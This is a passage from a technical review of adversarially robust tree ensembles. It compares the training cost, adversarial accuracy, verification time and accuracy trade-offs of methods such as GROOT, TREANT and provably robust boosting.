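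This would also explain the result on the blood-transfusion data, whose features are whole numbers, such as counts of months and donations. An attacker limited to changes of 0.1 cannot cross a threshold halfway between two whole numbers, so a natural tree would already be safe. A value of ε is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of the features.

### What training costs

The next table shows how training time for one feature grows with the number of points, n, and gives the median times that Gerlach and colleagues measured on a single processor core. Each range runs from the fastest data set to the slowest.

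| Method | Growth with n | Measured training time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | n log n | 0.04 to 0.62 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | n log n | 0.10 to 2.2 s |
| Chen and colleagues, search at each threshold | n² | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues, four placements, forest | n log n | 0.15 to 4.1 s |
| Chen and colleagues, four placements, boosted | n log n | 0.24 to 14 s |
| GROOT, forest | n log n | 0.40 to 3.2 s |
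| TREANT, forest | n² | 539 to 2,905 s, small data sets only |
| Andriushchenko and Hein, boosted | n² | 11 to 2,823 s |
| FPRDT, single tree | n log n | Not measured |
| PRAdaBoost, boosted | n log n per round | Not measured |

Vos and Verwer estimate that TREANT's training time doubles with every additional attack rule, because it works out all possible attacks in advance, and that its solver adds further time. In their tests on single trees, GROOT was about 100 times faster than TREANT on average. The conference version of their paper reports that GROOT trains trees and forests in seconds to minutes, where earlier methods needed hours.

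The measured times also reflect differences in tuning and implementation, not just in the algorithms. Gerlach and colleagues tuned each method separately, so the models differ in depth and number of trees, and some programs are better optimised than others. These differences cannot explain a gap of three or four orders of magnitude, but they could easily explain why GROOT took longer than the four placements on one data set and less time on another.

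### The 2025 comparison of whole pipelines

Gerlach and colleagues compared eight kinds of ensemble on six data sets. The wine, ionosphere and German credit sets have between 178 and 1,000 points. They used at most 10,000 points for the census, malware and fraud data. They gave each method 48 hours per data set for training, tuning and verification together, and repeated the experiment seven times.

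Unlike most earlier researchers, they did not train with the same ε that they used for testing. They chose the test value from the vulnerability of a plain forest, and tuned the training value together with settings such as tree depth. The tuning aimed for both high accuracy and high adversarial accuracy, and did so for the plain models too. The median adversarial accuracies were:

| Data set | Plain forest | Plain boosting | GROOT forest | Four-placement forest | TREANT forest | Four-placement boosting | Provably robust boosting |
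|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Ionosphere | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| German credit | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Census | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 | – | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Malware | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.57 | – | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Fraud | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.73 | – | 0.41 | 0.78 |

The last column shows Andriushchenko and Hein's method, which scored highest or joint highest on four of the six data sets. TREANT ran out of time on the three large data sets, and the eighth method, a forest trained on data with added random noise, has no results for them either. On German credit, this forest had the highest accuracy, 0.78, but the lowest adversarial accuracy, 0.50. Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack because an attacker picks the worst change rather than a typical one.

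Gerlach and colleagues recommend the GROOT and four-placement forests, which came close to the best robustness at a small fraction of the training time. They are less positive about four-placement boosting and say they are unsure why it did not improve robustness. However, its median score in their results was better than that of plain boosting on five of the six data sets, including the fraud data, where it scored 0.41 against 0.03 but was still far behind the robust forests.

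They also warn that a model can gain robustness by mostly predicting the majority class. Provably robust boosting scored 0.78 on the fraud data both with and without an attack, and a model that always predicts the same class would also have equal scores. Reporting the share of the most common class next to such results would make them much easier to interpret.

### Verification after robust training

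The same study measured how long an exact solver took to verify the finished models. The times ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds and depended mainly on the data set. On any one data set, the slowest method took about 100 times as long as the fastest.

| Ensemble | Verification compared with plain boosting | Verification compared with its own training |
|---|---|---|
| Four-placement boosting | Similar | No figure given |
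| Provably robust boosting | Slower, but often faster than forests | About 10 times faster |
| TREANT forest | Similar to provably robust boosting | Up to 1,000 times faster |
| GROOT and four-placement forests | About 10 times slower | 10 to 100 times slower |

Gerlach and colleagues conclude in their abstract that verification time does not correlate with training time. Later, they note that among the methods with good robustness, those that train slowly are quick to verify, and vice versa. They don't claim that this is a real trade-off, and see no reason why there should be one. The tuned models also differ in size, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of size.

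Anyone who tunes a model for adversarial accuracy has to verify every candidate, so for GROOT, verification takes most of the time. GROOT can still take far less time than TREANT. On the ionosphere data, a GROOT forest trains in about half a second. Even if verification takes 100 times as long, the total is under a minute, compared with 48 minutes to train the TREANT forest. To save time, Gerlach and colleagues suggest using approximate verifiers during tuning or checking fewer points, but their preliminary tests with a heuristic verifier gave inconsistent results.

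### Retraining on attacked cybersecurity data

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* also used Square Attack, a random search, to retrain ordinary ensembles. The table gives the Robustness Index under this attack before and after retraining, for phishing data and for UNSW-NB15, a network traffic dataset.

| Model and data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, phishing | 0.372 | 0.755 |
| Random forest, phishing | 0.769 | 0.720 |
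| XGBoost, network traffic | About 0.30 | About 0.37 |
| Random forest, network traffic | 0.184 | 0.340 |

The improvement for XGBoost on phishing is large. On network traffic, both models still score below 0.5, while a constant prediction would score at least 0.5. After retraining, the forest still classified only 7% of the test points correctly at ε = 0.3.

The smaller differences are uncertain. Each score comes from 300 test points, and the study gives the phishing forest's original score as 0.793 in one table and 0.769 in another. The forest's apparent loss of 0.049 is only about twice that discrepancy. The attack used just 150 queries per input, so the true robustness may be lower than the scores suggest, both before and after retraining.

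It is also unclear how realistic the phishing attacks are. The study describes the 48 features as having two or three possible values, and measures ε in standard deviations. A threshold midway between neighbouring values is at least one standard deviation from each if the feature has two values, and at least half a standard deviation if it has three evenly spaced values. A change of 0.3 standard deviations therefore cannot cross it. The successful attacks must have crossed thresholds placed elsewhere in the gap, or used features with more values than described. If the thresholds were elsewhere in the gap, the attacks rely on fractional values that no real web page could have, and rounding the inputs would stop them.

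Zaro's plain ensembles for network traffic, by contrast, were almost impossible to evade. The two studies used different data, models and attackers. Zaro's attacker could change only about half of the features, while the attacker here could change all of them independently, including byte and packet counts that depend on each other in real traffic.

### When robustness costs accuracy

Chen and colleagues trained boosted models on 11 data sets. Robust training lowered accuracy on seven, raised it on two and made no difference on two. The evidence for the losses is stronger than the evidence for their view that robust splitting acts as useful regularisation. Both gains were on small data sets, breast cancer and diabetes, and each amounted to two more correct predictions, out of 137 and 154 test points respectively. The single tree trained on the ionosphere data set gained more, but only four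 correct predictions out of 70. The largest losses were 8.5 percentage points on cod-rna and 5.1 on the particle-physics data set HIGGS, which have 271,617 and 500,000 test points, so chance cannot explain them.

On cod-rna, the training ε was probably much too large. Chen and colleagues trained with ε = 0.2, but an attacker needed an average change of only 0.054 to fool the finished model. At most 27% of the attacked points could therefore withstand a change of 0.2, since a larger share would push the average above 0.054. Always predicting the more common class would be correct on at least half of all points, however much an attacker changed them. The model lost accuracy because it was trained to resist large changes, yet it still failed to resist them on most of the attacked points.

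In Gerlach and colleagues' experiment, which used smaller, tuned values of ε, this loss of accuracy almost disappeared. On every data set, the accuracy of the GROOT and four-placement forests was between 0.03 below and 0.02 above that of the plain forest. On the fraud data, the GROOT forest matched the plain forest's accuracy of 0.77 and raised adversarial accuracy from 0.10 to 0.76. The plain forest's accuracy on that data did not depend on its fragile thresholds, because others would have separated the classes equally well.

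Limiting the size of the trees can also cause part of the accuracy loss, as with the robust stumps in the ten-point example. Chen and colleagues had to make some robust models deeper than the natural ones to match their accuracy, using a depth of 6 instead of 4 on the digits 2 and 6. On MNIST, making natural trees shallower did not bring their robustness close to that of the robust models.

A fair test also needs a strong ordinary baseline. Gerlach and colleagues tuned plain ensembles for robustness, and these could compete with the robust methods on the wine, German credit and census data. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite similar evidence for small single trees in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. A Rashomon set contains all the models that perform almost as well as the best one. According to Hsu and colleagues, a single sparse tree is usually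 fragile, but the Rashomon set of such trees includes some that perform as well as trees optimised directly for robustness. Most of the earlier comparisons did not select the natural tree for robustness, so they may overstate how much of the improvement requires a robust learning algorithm.
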